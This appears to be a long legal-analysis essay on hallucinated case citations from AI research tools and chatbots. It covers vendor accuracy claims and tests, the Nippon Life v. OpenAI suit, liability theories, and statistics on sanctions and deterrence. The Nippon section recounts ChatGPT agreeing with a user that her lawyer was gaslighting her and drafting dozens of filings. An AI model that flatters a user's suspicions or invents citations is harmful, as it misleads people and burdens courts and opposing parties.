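A lawyer misled about the law by a paid research product has a stronger complaint than someone misled by a free chatbot. The seller owns a database of real cases and may have advertised the AI built on it as safe. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its assistant, Lexis+ AI. Casetext, now part of Thomson Reuters, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw, said its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

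In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected these claims and tested three of the products. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. This lets the model work from the text of a real case instead of its memory of one. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong documents or the model misreads what it is given.

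The test used 202 legal questions. Some came from bar exams, some rested on a false premise, and others concerned overturned cases, disagreements between courts or facts about a particular decision. The researchers registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running almost all of them, so they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that did not support it. A separate grader who had not seen the first scores agreed with them on 85% of a sample.

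| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database, but none was nearly as reliable as advertised. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also left more questions unanswered than GPT-4 did, and they were not significantly more reliable when they did answer. Westlaw's tool stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a federal question, which no state court can do. It also quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real opinion by another judge.

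LexisNexis could say that it had kept its promise about the Wilgarten answer, because the link opened a real document. After the test, it released a new version with a more careful statement: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Even so, a lawyer who sees "hallucination-free" may well think that the cited case supports the argument, when the company is promising only that the case exists.

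These error rates are more than two years old and came from deliberately difficult questions, so they do not show how often a typical user gets a false answer today. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code to test eight systems built for research. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support.

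None of the eight is a commercial product, so the results do not update the figures for Westlaw or Lexis. They do show how much a vendor's error rate can depend on which errors it counts. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 gave answers with unsupported claims 20% of the time when paired with a keyword search and 36% when paired with a search that matches by meaning. Counting only outright contradictions reverses the order, with 11% for the keyword search and 5% for the search by meaning, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either system as the more reliable one.

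### The product as an excuse

Courts have not accepted the use of a specialist product as an excuse in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, where lawyers had used Lexis+ AI, in *United States v. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit case involving CoCounsel, or in *Hill v. Workday*. The problem has continued, and Demir mentions an October 2026 order in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal case in New York, about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

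This follows from Rule 11, under which the judge has to decide what inquiry the signer made. Buying a subscription is not an inquiry into any particular case. A lawyer with Westlaw also has less excuse than most people for not opening the decision, since the same product usually links to the full text.

The advertising could still matter when a judge must find bad faith to impose a sanction. A lawyer who had read that a product's citations were hallucination-free would have less reason to suspect them than Steven Schwartz had in *Mata* after his failed searches. That might spare the lawyer a finding of bad faith, but the vendor would not have to pay anything, because it is not before the court.

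Magesh and colleagues thought the products made lawyers choose between checking every statement, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and risking a breach of their duties of competence and supervision. The companies made the choice harder by publishing little about where their tools went wrong. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results.

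### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first prominent attempt to make a chatbot company pay for legal filings came from an opposing party that had to answer them. On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life, the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over the conduct of Graciela Dela Torre (Nippon Life, 2026). The account below is the insurer's, and no court has tested it.

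Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer approved her claim in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

On January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge or reopen the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and the case was over. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers, and on January 22 she filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. She then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. In February, the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her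 "second thoughts" about the settlement were not a valid reason.

By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Over the next year she filed 44 motions, memoranda and similar papers in that case. Nippon also counts 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof, though at least one filing appears in both counts. Nippon says she drafted all of them with the help of ChatGPT.

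The complaint mentions only one invented case. Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway* on arbitration clauses, with a volume and page number that lead to a dispute over unpaid overtime. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, the chatbot produced a summary with the same false reference and the same year. This is fairly good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT. But a tool that checked every citation would have removed *Carr* and left nearly all of the filings unchanged. Nippon mainly objects to the number of filings it had to answer, most of which it considers meritless for other reasons.

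The complaint makes three claims:

- Tortious interference with a contract. Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally, without justification, induced Dela Torre to break it.
- Abuse of process, meaning the use of court procedure for an improper purpose. Nippon says Dela Torre wanted revenge and OpenAI aided her.
- Unlicensed practice of law. Nippon says OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

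Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other expenses, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and that it neither has nor applies any legal expertise. OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her own cases could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also said users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises the motion as saying that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot.

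Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT in a motion for improving access to justice while describing it in the same motion as software that predicts words and cannot know or intend anything. These positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish allows, because books of standard legal forms have long helped people without lawyers, and books cannot know or intend anything either. The comparison fails when Dela Torre uploads her lawyer's letter, because a form book can't generate a claim that a particular reader's lawyer is manipulating her.

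In its reply, Nippon based its argument on OpenAI's state of mind instead of ChatGPT's. It said that a company is responsible for its tool under product liability law, and that OpenAI had shown its intent through the way it trained the model. It also alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. That monitoring is weak evidence of knowledge, because the complaint describes both automated safety systems and human reviewers and does not identify anyone at OpenAI who had read about this settlement.

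Nippon's own timeline also makes inducement harder to prove. Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and the complaint says she began using ChatGPT for legal help four days later. ChatGPT may have strengthened her resolve, but the idea seems to have been hers. Nippon argues more persuasively that a person with no legal training and painful hands could not have filed so many papers without ChatGPT. That shows that ChatGPT made the volume of filings possible, but not that OpenAI intended it.

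Kalish described the case as pending on October 9, 2026, and there was no reported ruling on the motion to dismiss by early December.

### Why licensing law is an awkward fit

Illinois has two statutes on the unlicensed practice of law. Nippon relied on the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and says that "no person" may practise law without a licence. Its complaint does not use the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 statute "the obvious fit" for a company accused of giving legal advice through a chatbot. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person, and that argument has more force under the Attorney Act than it would under a law aimed at companies.

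Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar conclusion using *Togstad v. Vesely*. In that case, the Minnesota Supreme Court said a lawyer-client relationship exists when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The decision helps Nippon only a little, because it concerns what a lawyer owes a client, not what counts as practising law. OpenAI can also point to its terms as a reason not to rely on the advice.

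Pierga quotes Eran Kahana, a lawyer and adviser to a Stanford group on AI and law, who thinks the important question is what a system "is built to refuse". Kahana says OpenAI built no mechanism for refusing to give personal legal advice. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025, to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon treats the lack of an earlier prohibition as evidence of complicity. By Kahana's standard, though, the new terms don't accomplish much, since they don't stop ChatGPT from answering users who ask for such advice anyway.

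Nippon is also an odd party to enforce these laws, which exist mainly to protect people who receive bad legal help. In *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 Illinois case that Kalish describes, the court said the licence requirement was meant to protect against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre received the help, and Nippon was her opponent. The passage of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes makes unlicensed practice a contempt of court but does not mention compensation for the other side.

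Even if Nippon won, licensing law would be poorly suited to dealing with fabricated citations, because it restricts who may give legal advice, whether or not the advice is right. An order against OpenAI could prevent a chatbot from drafting a motion even if every case it cited was real, but the order would not apply to a licensed lawyer who used the same chatbot and cited a fake case.

### Suing under the contract

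A lawyer fined over a false citation could try to recover the money from the company whose product supplied it, but the lawyer's contract with that company usually prevents this. In its 2024 and 2025 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI warned users not to treat the output as a sole source of truth and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous year. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, compared with the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. A large law firm buying a research product may be able to negotiate better terms, but a lawyer who works alone probably can't.

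Opponents such as Nippon never agreed to those terms, so the cap does not limit what they can claim. But they also have no contract to sue on, so they have to show that the vendor owed them some other duty.

### Misleading advertising

A customer might instead claim that the vendor misrepresented the product. This claim is most promising where the advertising was bold, as it was for legal research tools in 2023 and 2024. The customer would normally have to show that the statement was false and that relying on it was reasonable. LexisNexis could argue that its promise was not false because it covered only linked citations. Lawyers would have more trouble showing reasonable reliance. Under *Park v. Kim*, the rule that makes them responsible to the court for what they sign also requires them to read the authorities they cite, and it is hard to argue that an advertisement entitled them not to.

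Someone without a lawyer who had never heard of that duty could more plausibly claim to have relied on a promise of accuracy. But such people mostly use general chatbots, which come with warnings. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because of its warnings to users. The case was a defamation suit over a false accusation that ChatGPT had produced about a radio host. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) stressed that the journalist who received the accusation had immediately confirmed that it was wrong. Unlike the journalist, a self-represented litigant might believe an invented case and file it, but would have seen similar warnings.

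Regulators do not need to prove that any particular customer relied on an advertisement. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The case did not concern fabricated citations, but it shows that a company can pay for exaggerating what its legal AI can do. Magesh and colleagues warned legal research vendors about this kind of risk, noting that the vendors used "hallucination" in ways their customers might not expect.

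### Negligence and product liability

A plaintiff suing for negligence would argue that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, for example by showing users citations that it could have checked. In a product liability case, the plaintiff would argue that the product was defective. The main obstacle to both claims is that a fabricated citation usually causes only pure economic loss, meaning financial harm that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs recover such losses under either theory, partly because one mistake could otherwise make a company liable to an almost unlimited number of strangers.

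Illinois follows this rule under *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank*, a 1982 decision of its Supreme Court. The rule has an exception for businesses that carelessly supply information to guide others in their business dealings. A legal research company seems to fit that description better than the maker of a general chatbot. But the exception protects people who relied on the information, so it would not help the opponent. Avianca's lawyers, for example, never believed *Varghese* was real, and their costs came from trying to find it.

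In a California lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Like Nippon, they say the chatbot was practising a profession without a licence. But their claim concerns her death, so the rule against recovering purely financial losses does not bar it.

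Product liability also raises the question of whether words are a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit case, two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. It distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass because pilots use them as technical tools. A vendor would argue that a chatbot's answer is like the mushroom guide. An injured user could reply that a citation is more like a chart, because its whole function is to direct the reader to an exact place.

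The European Union has settled part of that question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, can presume a defect. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

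Even so, the directive will rarely help with a fabricated citation. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. According to its preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability, and information is not itself a product. A litigant fined for citing an invented case has suffered none of these harms, and a law firm could not claim because it is not an individual. National contract and negligence law may still allow some claims, but claimants would face obstacles much like the American ones.

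### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

Whether vendors should be liable is partly an economic question. Guido Calabresi, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that there is good reason to make whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply bear it. That person will then take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. For fabricated citations, that person could be the user, who can look up the case, or the vendor, who could check it before displaying it.

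The argument for leaving the loss with the user starts from the fact that people file only a small share of what chatbots write. A vendor would have to check every citation, including those in student essays and idle questions, while a user need check only the ones that go to court. If *v* is the vendor's cost of checking one citation, *u* is the user's cost, and *f* is the share of generated citations that someone files, the vendor's check is cheaper when

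*v* < *f* × *u*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lookup takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $10, and that one generated citation in a hundred reaches a court. The vendor would have to check all hundred, including the 99 that nobody files, so checking by the vendor is cheaper if each check costs less than 10 cents. A simple search of a database that the vendor already owns should cost far less than that.

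A good reply to this calculation is that the signer has to read the case anyway, to find out whether it supports the argument, and will discover then if it doesn't exist. Checking that the case exists therefore adds no work for a lawyer who does the job properly. The vendor's check helps only when the signer would have skipped the reading, and making the vendor pay might encourage more signers to skip it.

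How strong that reply is depends on whether signers respond to being held responsible. Courts have held them responsible since 2023, yet hundreds still filed invented cases in 2026. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has no reason to take the precaution, however easy it is. Vendors know about the problem, employ people who could reduce it, and can change a product for everyone at once. They are also better placed than the signer's opponent, who can't prevent the error and may spend days dealing with it.

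Some vendors lack the necessary data. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own large collections of case law, while the maker of a general chatbot would have to buy access or rely on free sources with gaps. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations returned no result on the free database CourtListener. A checker based on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and one based on GPT-5 flagged 25%. A false warning could lead a user to drop a good precedent.

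Better models can reduce the false alarms but may miss more errors. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of search tools, 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 41% for their GPT-5 checker. But Claude found 63% of the errors, while the GPT-5 checker found 84%. On the simplest task, most of the models they tested found more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. A vendor could mark citations it could not confirm as unverified rather than block them, which would at least tell users where to start checking.

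The case for leaving the check to the user also depends on where the court is, and it is stronger in Canada than in the United States. Canada has CanLII, a free national database that is generally complete for decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has said that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search" on the site. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases in the United States can charge up to $100 for a query. A government could reduce the cost of checking for both users and vendors by publishing all its case law for free.

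The vendor's advantage is smaller when the case is real but does not support the argument. The software then has to interpret the decision correctly, and *Hallucination-Free?* found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the false answers from Westlaw's tool. A second automated check can help. Demir used "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, to check a chatbot's choice of holding. Accepting the choice only when both systems gave the same answer halved the number of wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct ones. The check cost less than seven cents per thousand questions, excluding the cost of finding the relevant passage.

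Even if the errors are halved, someone still has to find the rest. Demir thinks the user should decide how cautious a tool is, because the stakes vary between filings. That makes sense for a law firm, which knows the possible consequences of a wrong citation, but less sense for someone like Dela Torre, who would first have to know that the setting mattered.

The costs of checking citations seem to justify dividing the job between vendors and lawyers. Vendors, particularly those that sell legal research, are usually better placed to check that a case exists, and lawyers are better placed to judge whether it supports their argument. American law mostly leaves the loss from both kinds of error with whoever signs the filing, who answers to the court and has little chance of recovering anything from the vendor. A court or legislature could make vendors pay part of the opponent's costs when a product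 presents a nonexistent case as real without any warning. But a general chatbot company might then find it cheaper to refuse legal questions altogether than to check its citations, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

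## What the record to late 2026 shows about deterrence

Making whoever signs a filing bear the loss makes most sense if the threat of a penalty gets signers to check. Judges and scholars often conclude from the growing number of cases that the threat doesn't work. In May 2025 a federal judge in Indiana fined a lawyer $6,000 for filing invented citations on three occasions, and noted that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Rodriguez cites that ruling in arguing for a stronger Rule 11. The same month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had "naively assumed" in 2023 that news of *Mata* would keep lawyers from making the same mistake.

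They may be right, but the number of cases depends on much more than how careful signers are.

### What the database includes

Most published counts come from one public database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists documents in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, a choice he describes as a judgment call. He leaves out accusations that no court took up, and he doesn't try to track every fake citation.

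Some entries are far from the typical invented case. In April 2023, Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer who had asked to intervene in a case and attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Another entry, from Manchester, England, comes from a press report, and it is unclear whether any court issued a formal decision.

Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted in the database in October 2026, only 116 record a professional sanction and only 158 record a dollar figure above $1, so the database is not a list of sanctions.

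Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice on opinions that discuss suspected hallucinations, which makes two other counts of these opinions possible. UNC Law Library compared all three counts in early June 2026.

| Source | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin (US entries) | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources have roughly the same number of federal cases, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. The Westlaw count is also easy to disrupt. The librarian who compared the sources had set up an automatic alert for new cases, and it stopped working when Westlaw reworded its notice. A researcher who missed the change could have mistaken the lack of alerts for a fall in fabricated citations.

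### How fast the count has grown

In 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries. By late December the worldwide total was about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government, and courts had issued about 90% of them that year. The total reached 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10.

Demir's slightly higher total of 2,203 includes 939 decisions from before 2026, but the database had only about 712 at the end of December 2025. About 227 of the older decisions, almost a quarter, were therefore added later. The count for the most recent months is thus always too low.

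Vaquill's breakdown of the American entries involving lawyers gives the following rates.

| Year | Entries | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 2024 | 14 | 0.04 |
| 2025 | 207 | 0.57 |
| 2026, to October 10 (283 days) | 361 | 1.28 |

The rate in 2026 was 2.25 times the rate in 2025, a rise from about four cases a week to about nine.

The numbers may not have kept accelerating during 2026. The worldwide database grew by about 5.3 entries a day from late December to mid-May, and by 5.0 a day from then until October 10. This could be the start of a plateau, but the earlier entries probably included much of the backlog from 2025, and many decisions from the later period may still be missing.

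### Why more cases don't prove that sanctions fail

The number of recorded cases is the product of several things:

recorded cases = *N* × *a* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *d* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of filings, *a* is the share drafted with AI, and *h* is the share of those drafts that contain a fabricated citation. Signers catch a share *c* of the bad drafts before filing them. Judges or opponents notice a share *d* of the rest, and a share *r* of those lead to a ruling in the database. Sanctions are supposed to raise *c*, but the number of rulings in the database also depends on the other five variables.

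The count alone doesn't show whether lawyers became more careful between 2025 and 2026, when it rose by a factor of 2.25. If the share of bad drafts they let through fell by a quarter while the other factors together tripled, the count would still rise by that much (3 × 0.75 = 2.25). If the other factors only doubled, the same rise would mean that lawyers had become slightly less careful.

New users alone probably can't explain the increase. In a March 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. If all the others had started by 2026, the number of users would have grown by about 85%. Existing users may also have given AI more of their drafting, though.

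More filings can explain part of the increase for self-represented litigants but not for lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found that people without lawyers started an average of 6,423 federal civil cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up 55% from 4,152 before it. Cases started by lawyers fell by 3%.

Detection and reporting have almost certainly improved. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas wrote that the court expected all parties to alert it to citation errors, which gives opponents another reason to report them. Westlaw has added a category for lawyers' use of AI to its index of American law, which should make the rulings easier to find.

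The most important missing number is how many AI-assisted filings contained no fabrications. Without it, nobody can say whether the 361 entries from 2026 are a larger or smaller share of AI-assisted work than the 207 from 2025.

### The tools changed too

Researchers have measured one of these factors, the errors in AI drafts, fairly directly. Liu and colleagues tested eight free ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, using 92 prompts. They worked backwards from court filings with hallucinated citations to write prompts that would produce similar documents. One prompt contains a plaintiff's financial circumstances and instructions to write an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a fee waiver, citing relevant cases.

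The researchers looked up the models' more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched references as errors, so the true number of errors may be higher.

The rise from 1.23% fabricated citations with the best model, a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001). If each citation has the same chance *e* of being fabricated, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a brief with *n* citations is

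1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Fabrication rate | Average fabrications in 20 citations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

On this estimate, lawyers who filed 20-citation drafts from free ChatGPT without checking them would have submitted a fake citation more than three times as often in late 2025 as in mid-2024, even with no change in their habits. Errors probably aren't independent, since a model may invent several cases on an obscure topic and none on a familiar one. That would lower both percentages, because the same number of fakes would appear in fewer briefs.

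Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times in other decisions, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version. Lawyers are less likely to know an obscure case by reputation, so a fake one stands out less.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in court cases this explains. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries, and about 57 of those involved ChatGPT or another GPT model. The experiment also stops in late 2025.

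The closest evidence on 2026 models is Demir's test of whether chatbots pick a holding when none of those supplied is right. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had the highest error rate, at 86%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest, at 38%. That is a big improvement, but choosing a holding is a different task from drafting a brief, so the test doesn't give a fabrication rate to compare with the 6.57%.

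### What a valid test would look like

A good study would start from filings instead of rulings about them. Researchers would take a random sample of briefs and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. They could then compare courts that adopted a certification rule with courts that didn't. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

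*R*₀ and *R*₁ are the shares of briefs with at least one fabricated citation in the courts with the rule, before and after it took effect. *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the shares in the comparison courts over the same two periods. The change in the comparison courts estimates what would have happened without the rule.

In an invented example, the share of briefs with fabricated citations rises from 2 to 5 per thousand in courts with the rule and from 2 to 7 per thousand in the others. The estimated effect is (5 − 2) − (7 − 2) = −2, meaning the rule prevented two such briefs per thousand. Someone who looked only at the courts with the rule would see fabrications more than double and conclude that the rule had failed.

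The method depends on the two groups of courts following parallel trends if neither had adopted a rule. There are several reasons to doubt that they would:

- **Adoption:** A judge may adopt a rule after an unusual run of fabricated citations. The number would probably have fallen anyway, and the rule would get the credit.
- **AI use:** It may grow faster in some places than others. Cohen-Sasson found complaints that looked AI-written concentrated in particular federal circuits.
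- **Other changes:** A court that adopts a rule may also start training lawyers or imposing heavier sanctions, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

Lawyers also appear before more than one judge. If a rule in one court makes them check their citations everywhere, filings in the comparison courts improve too, and the rule looks less effective than it is.

Using the public database instead of a sample would add another problem, because a judge who has just issued an order about AI probably looks harder for fake cases. If the order halved the number of fabrications and doubled the share the court noticed, the recorded count wouldn't change.

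Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could compare filings before two judges in the same courthouse, only one of whom has a certification order. The filers should be similar, which would remove much of the problem of uneven AI use. But the same local lawyers would appear before both judges, so the order's effect would spread more easily to filings before the judge without one.

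Researchers could also compare Florida with states that did not change their rules. Florida's new signature rule took effect statewide on June 15, 2026, including in courts whose judges had never seen a fabricated citation. Researchers would have to exclude or separate the parts of Florida that already had AI orders, because the new rule replaced an old one there.

Any such study would have to be large. If 1% of briefs contained a fabrication and a rule cut that to 0.5%, researchers would need about 11,000 briefs in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They couldn't check them all with free data alone. When Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, the free database CourtListener had no match for about one in ten, mostly because those citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

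No published study seems to have run this comparison, either for certification rules or for sanctions.

### Weaker comparisons

If the threat of professional discipline were a strong deterrent, cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than cases involving self-represented litigants. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 114 American cases involving lawyers in the database and 160 involving self-represented litigants. A year later, Vaquill counted 587 and 885. The total for lawyers was 5.1 times as large as a year earlier, and the total for self-represented litigants was 5.5 times as large.

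That small difference is consistent with deterrence, but the growing number of lawsuits by people without lawyers could easily explain it. The similar growth isn't good evidence against deterrence either, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster over that year, or faced opponents who were more likely to check their citations and report what they found.

Comparing the months before and after a heavy sanction is no easier. One of Rodriguez's tables lists 41 rulings that sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11. Eighteen came in the 25 months before the *ByoPlanet* order of July 17, 2025, which led to an award of more than $85,000, and 22 came in the four months after it. Rulings lag behind the conduct they punish, so this increase doesn't by itself show that the order failed to deter. In *Mata*, 16 weeks passed between the brief and the penalty, so some of the lawyers sanctioned that autumn had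 probably filed their briefs before they could have heard of *ByoPlanet*.

Dating each case by its filing would fix that problem. Researchers could then use an interrupted time series to test for a jump or a change of slope at a known date. Cohen-Sasson applied this method to self-representation and found no significant jump when ChatGPT appeared, but a much steeper rise afterwards. For sanctions, the summer of 2025 would still be difficult to interpret, because Judge Manasco removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* within days of the *ByoPlanet* order, and GPT-5 came out two weeks after that.

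Pfefferkorn found only five repeat offenders, which is slightly more encouraging. But courts had decided most of the cases that same year, which left little time for anyone to reoffend and get caught.

### Whether checking pays

Rodriguez bases the case for stronger sanctions on a standard theory of deterrence, in which people weigh the benefits of misconduct against how certain, severe and swift the punishment would be.

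Assume that the brief cites 20 cases and that checking each one takes nine minutes at $300 an hour, for a total of $900. Assume also that the lawyer bears that cost and that the only risk is a payment of $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count. (That median mixes fines with fee awards.) If *p* is the chance that filing the brief unchecked leads to a penalty, checking pays when

*p* × $3,000 > $900

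or when *p* is above 30%.

The lawyer is penalized only if the brief contains a fake citation and the court punishes it. At GPT-5.1's error rate, 74% of such briefs would contain one, and courts would have to penalize about 40% of those for checking to save as much as it costs. At the best 2024 rate, only 22% would contain one. Even if courts caught and fined every one, the expected penalty would be about $660, and checking would still cost more than it saved. A more accurate tool therefore weakens the financial incentive to check its output.

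Courts very probably fine lawyers for fewer than 40% of the briefs that contain fakes. Even among the American lawyer cases in the database, where someone has already noticed the problem, only 27% list a dollar amount.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Cost of checking | Loss if penalized | Checking pays if the chance of a penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $3,000 (median) | 30% |
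| $200 (two minutes per case, to confirm that it exists) | $3,000 | 6.7% |
| $900 | $50,000 (a guess that includes lost clients and reputation) | 1.8% |
| $900 | $110,204 (largest penalty) | 0.8% |

Lawyers have good reason to check their citations because they risk losing clients or their licence, and fines of the usual size add little to that.

Who pays for the lawyer's time also matters. A lawyer who bills by the hour can usually charge the client for checking, but one who works for a share of the winnings can't. Plaintiffs' lawyers, who more often work for a share, were responsible in 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases and defence lawyers in 31%. That fits the theory, but plaintiffs' lawyers may also tend to work in smaller firms with less help.

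The theory assumes that lawyers know they are taking a risk. Steven Schwartz apparently didn't know this in early 2023. Ignorance had become a less convincing explanation by 2025, when most lawyers in the survey Rodriguez cites were worried about AI's grasp of legal ethics. Liu and colleagues found lawyers who blamed a lack of time instead, and a larger fine might lead them to make time.

### Proposals to amend Rule 11

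Jessica Gunder, a law professor, argued in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024) that the rule was badly suited to fabricated citations. As Rodriguez summarises her argument, the rule excludes discovery disputes, makes sanctions procedurally difficult, and lets offenders avoid them by withdrawing the filing. She expected courts to punish only lawyers who knowingly made false statements or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

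That prediction was too pessimistic. Rodriguez found more than 40 Rule 11 sanctions by November 2025, and many courts required only unreasonable conduct to impose sanctions. But Gunder was right about discovery, as *Johnson* showed.

Raymond Brescia, another legal scholar, expects sanctions to have "some deterrent effect" but thinks courts also need rules that apply before anyone files a fake case, such as disclosure requirements. These rules can warn people who don't know about the risk, an advantage not included in the calculation above. Pfefferkorn suggests that warning lawyers effectively may require a declaration from every lawyer in every case, along with compulsory training. Even then, she expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and file fabricated citations anyway.

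Rodriguez would keep Rule 11 as the main tool and make three changes to its text:

- **One standard:** Judges who act on their own initiative would ask whether the lawyer's conduct was objectively reasonable, as they do when an opponent requests sanctions. Most federal appeals courts already take this approach. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", and the Second Circuit requires bad faith.
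- **No safe harbour:** The 21-day period for withdrawing a paper without penalty would not apply to nonexistent authorities. An opponent who asked for sanctions would have to swear to the efforts made to find them. A prompt withdrawal could still reduce the penalty.
- **Fees in more cases:** A judge could order payment of the opponent's costs without waiting for the opponent to file a motion.

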